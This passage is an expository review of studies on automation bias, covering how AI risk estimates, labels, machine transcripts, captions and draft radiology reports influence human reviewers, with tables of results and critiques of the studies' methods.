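Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. When it was right, the three groups' scores were within three points of each other. The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias for those cases, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

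Experience may have made the senior radiologists wary of software, but better readers should lose less from wrong labels even if they are no warier, because they have better evidence of their own to weigh against the label. The ideal reader in the earlier example, who got 80% of images right alone, got only about half right when the label was wrong. Under the same assumptions, a reader who gets 90% right alone and uses the labels equally well will get about 77% right when the label is wrong. She loses 13 points, compared with about 30 for the first reader, though neither relies too much on the labels. To separate wariness from skill, a researcher would have to know how well each radiologist reads without suggestions.

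Trainees showed a much sharper divide in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases. Ten were early in their training, and ten were advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. A language model wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case had a written description of the findings, with no images, and a line giving the AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. Each case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of the two.

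| | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents: correct BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early residents: correct management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: correct BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: correct management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

"Management" here means the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening. On malignant cases, early residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a suitable estimate and 48% with a wrong one. The corresponding figures for advanced residents were 88% and 96%, a difference small enough to be chance.

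Wrong estimates thus barely lowered the performance of residents with four or five years of training, while radiologists with more than 15 years' experience had scored 37 points lower on wrongly labelled mammograms than on rightly labelled ones. The difference is probably due to the residents reading written cases rather than mammograms. A written case describes the shape and edges of a lump, so a resident who knows what those features imply can tell that a low risk estimate is wrong. On a mammogram, she would first have to recognise the features, and the label could influence her as she did so. The advanced residents evidently noticed the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 5 for suitable estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early residents.

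A wrong annotation can change what reviewers do without changing how they interpret the evidence. When the AI showed a wrong estimate, 19.4% of residents who chose the correct BI-RADS group still chose the next step that the estimate implied. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe this as delegating responsibility. The reverse, a wrong group with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

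This experiment also lacked an unaided group, and it had only ten residents at each level. Early residents got the BI-RADS group right in just 44% of malignant cases even with a suitable estimate, so some of their errors came from lack of knowledge. Other research supports the same conclusion, though. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe a study of brain aneurysms in which false marks made every reader more suspicious, but caused fewer false calls among highly experienced neuroradiologists than among inexperienced readers.

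### Faint signs and clear ones

Experienced readers can still miss cancers when the signs are faint. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital, half of whom had been diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the examinations, with two reading each one separately. If either saw something abnormal, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They read all the images without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that showed a score from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas.

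| | Cancers recalled (sensitivity) | Healthy women passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

In relative terms, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Mean reading time fell by 38%, from 21 to 13 seconds, but practice may explain some of this drop because the reading with AI always came second.

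The first two rows show how much the mix of cases matters. The study radiologists recalled far more women than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and unconsciously became readier to recall women. The AI system's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. When the radiologists saw its scores, their decisions moved part of the way towards the system's.

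A change in threshold explains only part of the result. Calculated from the published figures, d′ (how well radiologists tell cancers from healthy images) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 with the software. The criterion c moved from −0.2 to +0.2, which means they required more evidence before recalling anyone. Still, they missed 39 women with cancer whom they had recalled in the first round, and found only 16 cancers they had missed before. Some of these changes would have happened in any second reading. But a second reader and a discussion did not prevent the net loss of 23 detected cancers, perhaps because everyone in the discussion had seen the same AI score.

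The radiologists mostly changed their minds about doubtful findings. Between the two rounds, those in one of the two reading positions dropped 30% of the findings they had rated "probably benign", and those in the other dropped 48%, but both groups rarely dropped findings with higher ratings. Most of these women were healthy, so dropping the findings was often a good use of the software. The radiologists seldom changed their minds when an image had three or more signs of cancer. With AI, the number of invasive cancers they found fell from 134 to 119 for tumours of up to 15 mm, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

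It is unclear from this study whether experience helped. One reader dropped 41% of her positive findings, while the other two, who shared a single reader position, together dropped 21% of theirs. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe the first reader as the least experienced of the three in their methods, but as the more experienced in a note to their results.

### Confidence and time pressure

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tumour sample are cancerous, because genetic tests are unreliable if too few of them are. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate this percentage for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The predictions came from a working system, which was very accurate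 on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI followed it to the wrong side, compared with 29 in which the AI's advice corrected a mistake.

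The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It would be higher as a share of the cases where a wrong prediction could have overturned a right answer. The figure is therefore not comparable with the very low scores on wrongly labelled mammograms, which also include mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own.

Because the answers were percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could also look at how far each expert moved towards the machine. They treated the final answer as a weighted average:

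final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × machine's prediction

A w of 0 means the expert ignored the machine's prediction, and a w of 1 means she adopted it. In the fitted model, the machine's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. If a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the machine predicts 40%, a w of 0.44 moves her estimate to about 29%, which is above the threshold. She may then order a test that misses a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

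Under time pressure, the weight reviewers gave the machine rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 judgements in each condition), but the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also compared the effects of experience and confidence, using a reliance score that runs from 0 (no change from the first estimate) to 1 (full adoption of the machine's value). The countdown raised the average score from 0.48 to 0.54. The score was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, on a four-step scale from under five years to over 15, so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 below the least experienced. It was also 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided reading, on a five-point scale, though this result was of borderline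 statistical significance. For confidence in the AI-aided reading, the score was 0.08 higher per point. People may rely on the machine more when they feel confident, but it seems at least as likely that they feel more confident after seeing and adopting its answer.

These numbers probably overstate the AI's influence, because people rarely give the same estimate twice and the experts never did a second round without AI. A pathologist who guessed 20% in the first round might say 28% two weeks later without any help. If that change brings her closer to the truth, and the AI's prediction is also close to the truth, the model will attribute the change to the AI. The reliance score has a similar weakness, since it also rises when someone moves away from the AI's prediction. Estimates made in a hurry probably vary more, and those of experienced pathologists may vary less, which could explain some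 of the differences that Rosbach and colleagues found.

The workers in *Deciding Fast and Slow* also followed wrong predictions more often when they had less time, although that trend was weak. Research in other fields is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. An AI's answer can also reassure reviewers without leading them to look again. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe a study in which ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. The residents changed the final category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually raising it. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time.

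### Pay, effort and attitude

Outside medicine, researchers can recruit enough people to test several influences at once. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Each worker checked ten tables. The suggested figures for the first three were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers scored workers on the other seven, four of which had incorrect suggestions.

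The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how workers treated the rest. This is some evidence that the large gaps in the mammography experiment were not mainly due to its ten correct opening suggestions, though three suggestions may be too few to build trust. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

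Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The first group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work mainly made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, which would matter most in a task where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

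Offering a bonus made no clear difference, but the test was weak. Only the most accurate tenth of workers would receive the £0.75 bonus, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per worker, on top of a £1.95 fee. Professionals may respond more to responsibility than to money. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that reviewers who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias, though his experiment did not test this.

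Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Most of the suggestions in the scored tables were wrong, so general scepticism might work less well with a more accurate system. Beck and colleagues assigned the bonus and the typing at random, but not attitudes, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that made them better checkers.

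Workers' knowledge of the task also made a large difference. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. The study had no group working without suggestions, so some of the missed errors may not have been caused by trust in the machine.

### Does it help to know about AI?

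In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know a little about AI to trust it too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hard to see and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

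In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when an AI advised them. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who trusted AI more in general also changed their answers more often, as did those who had done badly in practice. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

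However, these switching rates count good and bad changes alike, so they don't measure automation bias by themselves. The advice was right only about half of the time, no better than chance in a choice between two answers, but participants didn't know this. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

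Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

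The cadets were more likely than the others to find AI exciting, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may have helped. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52%, and someone that accurate should usually ignore contrary advice that is no better than a coin toss. They also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

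Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no more willing to take good advice. This comparison is doubtful because the figures seem to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, which should have left about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. But they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as there were in total.

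The two aircraft studies differ on who is easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn linked switching to background in AI, trust in it and success in practice. Kahn and colleagues later analysed the cadets and the younger public together and found that none of these clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The later analysis covered only 870 rounds, so it could have missed modest effects. It also counted only harmful changes, whereas some of the people who switched most often in the first study may have had more mistakes to correct.

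## Do machine-written captions, transcripts and draft reports change what people see and hear?

A caption, transcript or draft report describes the material for the reviewer, while a box or a BI-RADS category leaves most of the description to them. Suppose a moderator opens a clip of two men in a doorway, one with his hand on the other's shoulder. A box around the men would show her where to look. The caption "A man shoves another man out of a bar during an argument" focuses on the hand and omits most of the scene. It also implies that the man wants the other to leave, that an argument is the reason, and that the building is a bar. If she reads the caption before she watches the clip, she may never notice that the man could be steadying a drunk friend.

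A description is also harder to assess than a label. A label can have a single accuracy figure, but this caption contains at least five claims. If five claims are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all five are right only 77% of the time. A reviewer who confirms that there are two men in a doorway has checked the easiest part, and may accept the rest without checking it.

### Labels and memory

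Psychologists studied how words affect people's memory of pictures long before software wrote captions. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Language on the Reproduction of Visually Perceived Form*, Carmichael, Hogan and Walter (1932) showed two groups the same ambiguous drawings but gave each group different names for them. For example, one group heard two circles joined by a line called "eyeglasses", and the other heard them called "dumbbells". When people later drew the figures from memory, they often made them look more like the object named.

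Loftus and Palmer (1974) found a similar effect with film in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*. Students watched car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, and 32 when it said they "contacted" each other. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students a week later whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had been asked about cars that "smashed" said they had, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

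Both experiments tested people's memory of a picture they could no longer see. A reviewer can usually look at the source again, so a caption may affect her less. The results are more relevant to someone who watches a long recording once and writes about it afterwards.

### Transcripts of unclear recordings

The clearest evidence that text can change perception comes from audio recordings. Australian courts allow police to provide transcripts to help juries make out covert recordings. Fraser (2018) tested the effect of such transcripts in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, playing one minute of a very unclear recording from a murder trial to 76 native English speakers. The listeners first wrote down what they heard without any help.

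She then asked about half of them to find the phrase "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up to loosely fit the sounds. The others looked for "At the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript that had played a crucial part in the conviction. Earlier research had shown the phrase was inaccurate. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked, and most then wrote a second transcript.

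| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the phrase before any suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Definitely or possibly heard it in the expected place when asked to find it | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it afterwards | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |
| Wrote it after looking for the other phrase instead | 4 of 31 | 0 of 30 |

The last row is a control, and it shows that listening again had only a small effect. Some of the 37 may have gone along with a request that implied the phrase was there, since fewer people went on to write it down. But the suggestion also affected what people wrote for another part of the recording. There, 11 of the 30 people who had listened for "Adelaide bank account" wrote the word "bank", compared with only 2 of 76 before any suggestion. Nobody had told them to expect the word there, so going along with the request is a poor explanation.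 Fraser attributes the change to a general feeling that the conversation was about banks.

People may even accept a false phrase where there is no speech. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, used four seconds of heavy breathing from the emergency call in which David Bain, a New Zealander, reported finding his family murdered. A police officer later thought he heard Bain say "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this, and the court cut the passage from the recording before Bain's retrial, which ended in his acquittal.

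None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the officer's phrase unprompted, and 19 heard no words. When the researchers mentioned that some people heard it, about half agreed that Bain might have said it. It is easy to agree that he might have, but most of those who agreed were also confident in what they heard. The researchers gave half the students this suggestion first and then offered "I can't breathe", which some of the experts had tentatively proposed. All but one of the students in this half who had accepted the officer's phrase then changed their minds.

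In this experiment, people usually accepted the latest suggestion, whereas an anchor continues to influence people as they adjust away from it. The officer's version may have had a slight lasting effect, since 17 of 25 students accepted "I can't breathe" after hearing his version, compared with 21 of 25 who received "I can't breathe" first. But a difference of four people could easily be chance. An earlier experiment with the same call and 190 participants, *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011), suggests that the effect can be more persistent. As Fraser and Kinoshita recount, people continued to hear the officer's phrase despite evidence that the transcript was wrong, and the phrase influenced their opinion of Bain's guilt. Perhaps people are more likely to stop mishearing a phrase when given a plausible alternative than when given a reason to doubt what they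 heard.

Australian judges tell juries to rely on their own ears and use the transcript only as an aid. This can lead to the double counting described earlier. A juror hears a phrase because she has read it, then treats what she heard as independent evidence that the transcript is right. Cleaning up the recording may not help. *'Enhancing' forensic audio* reports that processing can make a recording sound clearer without making it reliably easier to understand, and can make the phrases in a misleading transcript seem more plausible.

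People wrote all of the suggested phrases in these experiments. The effect should carry over to machine transcripts, because it occurred even when the suggestion came from unnamed "people", and it was much stronger when the words fitted the sounds. Speech recognition software is unlikely to provide a reliable check. Loakes (2022) concluded that such systems can't transcribe indistinct covert recordings or prove that a transcript is right. Newer systems use very large language models, according to *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, and this may make their guesses more fluent even where the sound provides little information. The same problem could affect police reports that software drafts from body-camera recordings.

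Listeners have a better chance of catching a transcript's mistakes when the speech is clear. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that transcribers who corrected automatic drafts could work in half the time and produce transcripts of similar quality, but warns that this method can introduce bias, depending on how conscientious the transcriber is.

Errors in a transcript can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, had 207 online workers watch talks by speakers with various accents, with either accurate or error-prone subtitles. Viewers rated the speaker and the content lower when the subtitles had errors. The penalty was similar for all accents, but speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents, so speakers with those accents would probably get lower ratings in practice.

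### Captions for people who cannot see the image

Much of the research on how people respond to machine-written captions involves blind people, who can't compare the words with the image. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed six Twitter users who were blind or had minimal light perception as they went through 14 tweets captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that captions would sometimes be wrong, and explained that openings such as "I'm not really sure but I think" signalled low confidence.

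Participants still tended to explain away the mismatch when a caption didn't fit a tweet. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong those who think the country's best days are over. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that an older man on a skateboard would suit the message. This participant had said she trusted the captions only about half the time and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have retweeted this one.

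MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings online with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Each participant went through ten tweets with captions that included how confident the software was. Some participants received positive wording, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others the negative equivalent, "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". Two further versions replaced the percentages with phrases such as "I'm really confident". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each caption improved their understanding of the image.

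| Average rating | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Caption fitted the tweet | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Caption clashed with the tweet | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The clashing captions were all at least partly wrong, and negative wording also lowered trust in them from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording for this reason, although it made no clear difference to trust in the captions overall. Percentages worked no better or worse than words.

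However, two of the four captions that fitted their tweets were also wrong. The software had mistaken two otters for a bear in one and basil for broccoli in the other. Negative wording seems to have made people rely more on whether a caption suited the tweet, which helps them catch absurd errors but not plausible ones. The differences were also small, and the analysis appears to have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which would exaggerate the statistical evidence.

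People may be more careful with their own pictures. In *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao, 2018), visually impaired participants did not completely trust computer-generated descriptions of their photos. Some compared the descriptions with what they remembered photographing, and most asked a sighted person to check before posting anything on Facebook. They had more to compare a description with than MacLeod and colleagues' participants did, and more to lose by posting the wrong picture. Some of the difference may also arise because people don't always do what they report doing, as with the woman who said she checked with her daughter.

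### Radiologists who edit a machine's draft

Radiologists can check a draft report against the image and correct it, but whatever they don't change becomes part of the final report, so an error can remain without anyone actively agreeing with it. People tend to build on the text they are given. In *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (Ng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), 18 researchers wrote new captions for figures from their own papers, and most began by copying large parts of an AI-generated caption, which they then revised. They already knew what their figures showed, so the study is evidence about how people write, not how they see.

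Drafts save radiologists time, but this could be because they type less or because they look less. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked eye movements to find out. Eight readers, from medical students to residents with about four years' experience, reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways: writing free text, filling in a form that listed possible findings, and correcting the same form after an AI system had filled it in. Khoobi and colleagues compared the results with the majority opinion of six radiologists using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

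| | Free text | Form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Eye movements on the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |

Most of the reduction in time and eye movements came from the form itself. Eye movements fell further when the AI filled in the form, but the drop was small enough to be chance, so there is no clear evidence that the AI's answers made readers search the X-ray less.

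The AI system alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers who corrected its answers. Khoobi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers engaged critically with the form. But it also means their corrections, on balance, moved the reports away from the experts' opinion. That looks more like the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found than like over-reliance. The average could still hide both, since Khoobi and colleagues do not give separate results for the findings the AI got wrong.

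In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, working from a simulated AI draft for half of them and from a standard template for the rest. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and to add one to three errors in half of the cases. Drafts reduced the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in the reports based on drafts and 0.38 in those based on the template, a difference that could be due to chance.

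Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors remained, but their averages give a rough limit. The 30 reports based on drafts contained about eight clinically significant errors. If about 15 of those drafts had planted errors, there were between 15 and 45 to find. If all eight remaining errors came from the drafts, roughly a fifth to a half of the planted errors remained. The true share could be lower if some of the eight were the readers' own mistakes, or higher because the count left out minor errors.

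The comparison group also started from ready-made text, a template that described a normal chest, so a reader who left a line unchanged could miss a disease. The experiment therefore shows that drafts with some errors may be no worse than a template that describes a healthy patient. It was also very small, and four of the paper's seven authors worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

In a larger experiment by Hong and colleagues, an AI draft seems to have changed how radiologists interpreted one image. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. Three of the five reported a nodule on one X-ray when working alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. The AI draft instead mentioned "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. With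 the draft, four radiologists reported calcifications and only one still reported a nodule. The change matters because a nodule may need follow-up to rule out cancer. The draft may have been right, and one X-ray can't show how often this happens.

Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment in which draft reports cut radiologists' average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Report quality improved, and the radiologists became better at detecting some conditions.

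Hong and colleagues later found that radiologists approved more drafts unchanged as time went on. The researchers suggest that this reflects growing confidence in the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Radiologists may have learned when the drafts were reliable, or they may have checked less carefully. A researcher could test these explanations by placing known errors in both early and late drafts.

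Average quality has held up or improved in hospitals too. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited drafts scored slightly higher for report quality than those who wrote their own reports (4.36 compared with 4.12). HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) reports that radiologists at work documented X-rays faster with drafts and maintained clinical quality. But a good average doesn't rule out harm in the cases where the draft is wrong, as the pathology and mammography experiments showed.

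No study seems to have directly measured what share of a draft's errors radiologists leave in. AI drafts can contain many errors. Hong compared chest X-ray reports from several AI models and found hallucination rates between 5% and 55%, according to RSNA. However, in one large comparison summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers judged that radiologists' reports had missed something almost as often as AI reports had (17.8% versus 18.5%).

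*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* comes closest to measuring how often a wrong suggestion leads people to abandon a correct answer. A language model suggested diagnoses based on the written findings from brain scans, without using the scans themselves. With its help, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 25.6% of cases, and about four in five of these changes were correct. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 93%, but they got about 6% of the cases wrong that they had got right alone. Some of those changes might have happened on any second reading. The 6% is also a share of all the cases they had got right alone, including those where the model's suggestion was correct, so the risk when it is wrong could be higher.

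### Captions for people who can see the image

No published controlled experiment seems to have had sighted reviewers read a caption from a vision-language model (software that describes images in words) before judging an image or video. Sánchez suggests that fluent, confident text could make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Research on human-written text can fill part of the gap. Wrong advice can lower physicians' accuracy whether they think it came from an AI or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that people wrote all of the advice in one such experiment, by Gaube and colleagues. A caption's content could therefore mislead people even if they have no special trust in machines. But the same paper cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more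 heavily than human ones for the same error rate, so a reviewer who has caught several mistakes in a machine's captions may distrust the next one more than if a colleague had made the same mistakes.

An experiment on captions could use short, ambiguous clips, like the one of the two men in the doorway. Some reviewers would see only the clip, some would see it with a box around the people, and others would first read a caption that gives a false detail or attributes a false intention to them. All of the reviewers could replay the clip as they answered. The questions should cover details that the caption leaves out as well as those it mentions. Reviewers who merely defer to the caption should make extra mistakes only about what it mentions. If the caption has changed how they see the scene, they may also report an angry face or a clenched fist that isn't there, just as Fraser's listeners heard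 "bank" in a part of the recording where nobody had suggested it.

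## Does it help to say that an annotation came from a machine and may be wrong?

Machine-written captions and reports often carry a notice such as "AI-generated. May contain errors. Check carefully." Such notices are easy to add, and they combine three messages that could affect a reviewer differently. Knowing that a machine made the annotation could change how much she trusts it. Knowing how often such annotations are wrong should change how much evidence she needs before she overrules one. Being told to check carefully, or to beware of her own bias, could make her search the source material more thoroughly.

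The error rate should be the most useful of these, because it determines how much weight to give an annotation. If software chooses between two labels, a reviewer should usually follow it when it is right 93% of the time and almost ignore it when it is right 55% of the time. The warning "may contain errors" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide.

### Human or computer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether the stated source of a label matters. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who looked at 12 pairs of similar-looking faces on paper and rated on a seven-point scale how certain they were that each pair showed the same person or different people. One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for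 one group and to a human for the other. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the faces.

The table shows how much more often volunteers answered "same" when the label read "same person" than when it read "different people".

| Stated source of the label | Faces of the same person | Faces of different people |
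|---|---|---|
| Computer | 5.8 percentage points | 8.7 percentage points |
| Human | 5.2 percentage points | 8.3 percentage points |

The two sources had almost identical effects. Similar proportions of volunteers said they trusted a computer (56%) and a human (53%) to identify someone, although more said they did not trust a human (18%) than a computer (8%). The rest weren't sure. Sources that people trust very differently might produce a bigger difference in behaviour.

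Labels from both sources seem to have affected the volunteers' threshold for deciding that two faces were the same person. The criterion c was 0.27 when the label read "different people" and 0.05 when it read "same person", while d′, which measures how well people tell matching faces from non-matching ones, showed no clear change. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had also found that people did worse on wrongly labelled faces, and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues argue that such a distraction would have lowered d′.

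Every label in this experiment had a stated source, so the results don't show whether people treat a label differently when they aren't told where it came from. But telling people that an annotation came from an AI is not enough to prevent over-reliance. The workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues believed that their figures came from an AI and still accepted many wrong ones.

### Stating the accuracy

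Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested whether people make better use of a system when they know its exact accuracy. In two experiments, 284 online participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 pairs, for which about two-thirds of the participants saw labels from a simulated face-recognition system. One version of the system was right on 92.9% of pairs and the other on 54.8%. The researchers told participants the exact figure in the first experiment, but in the second they said only that the system would be right on "most" trials.

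| System and what participants knew | Correct alone | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 92.9% accurate, exact figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% accurate, "most" trials | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% accurate, exact figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% accurate, "most" trials | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Knowing the figure made no detectable difference with either system. Participants improved with the stronger system, but they would have done better still by copying every label.

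The weaker system hardly changed participants' accuracy, and Carragher and Hancock infer that people could tell its labels were poor even without being told its accuracy rate. But the averages would look much the same if people had followed both systems equally closely. In another of their experiments, correct labels raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points and wrong labels lowered it by about 10, though the estimate for wrong labels comes from only four pairs of faces. If the weaker system's labels had the same effects, its 46 correct and 38 wrong labels would almost cancel out, changing accuracy by less than half a point. The same calculation for the stronger system, with 78 correct labels and six wrong ones, gives a gain of about 7 points, which matches the observed gain. People may therefore have given labels from a system barely better than chance about as much weight as labels from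 a far better one, even when they knew the accuracy rates. Separate scores for correctly and wrongly labelled pairs would show whether they did.

In that other experiment, participants knew the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, yet they averaged only 83.5% with its help, so they must have overruled at least 14% of its correct labels. They had good reason to rely on the system more, but knowing its accuracy did not persuade them to.

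A general accuracy figure also doesn't show which labels are wrong. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 people that a system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants' accuracy still fell on the pairs of faces that the system got wrong, even though they had answered on their own before seeing its labels. Carragher and Hancock found that wrong labels lowered accuracy even on pairs that about 90% or more of people had judged correctly without help.

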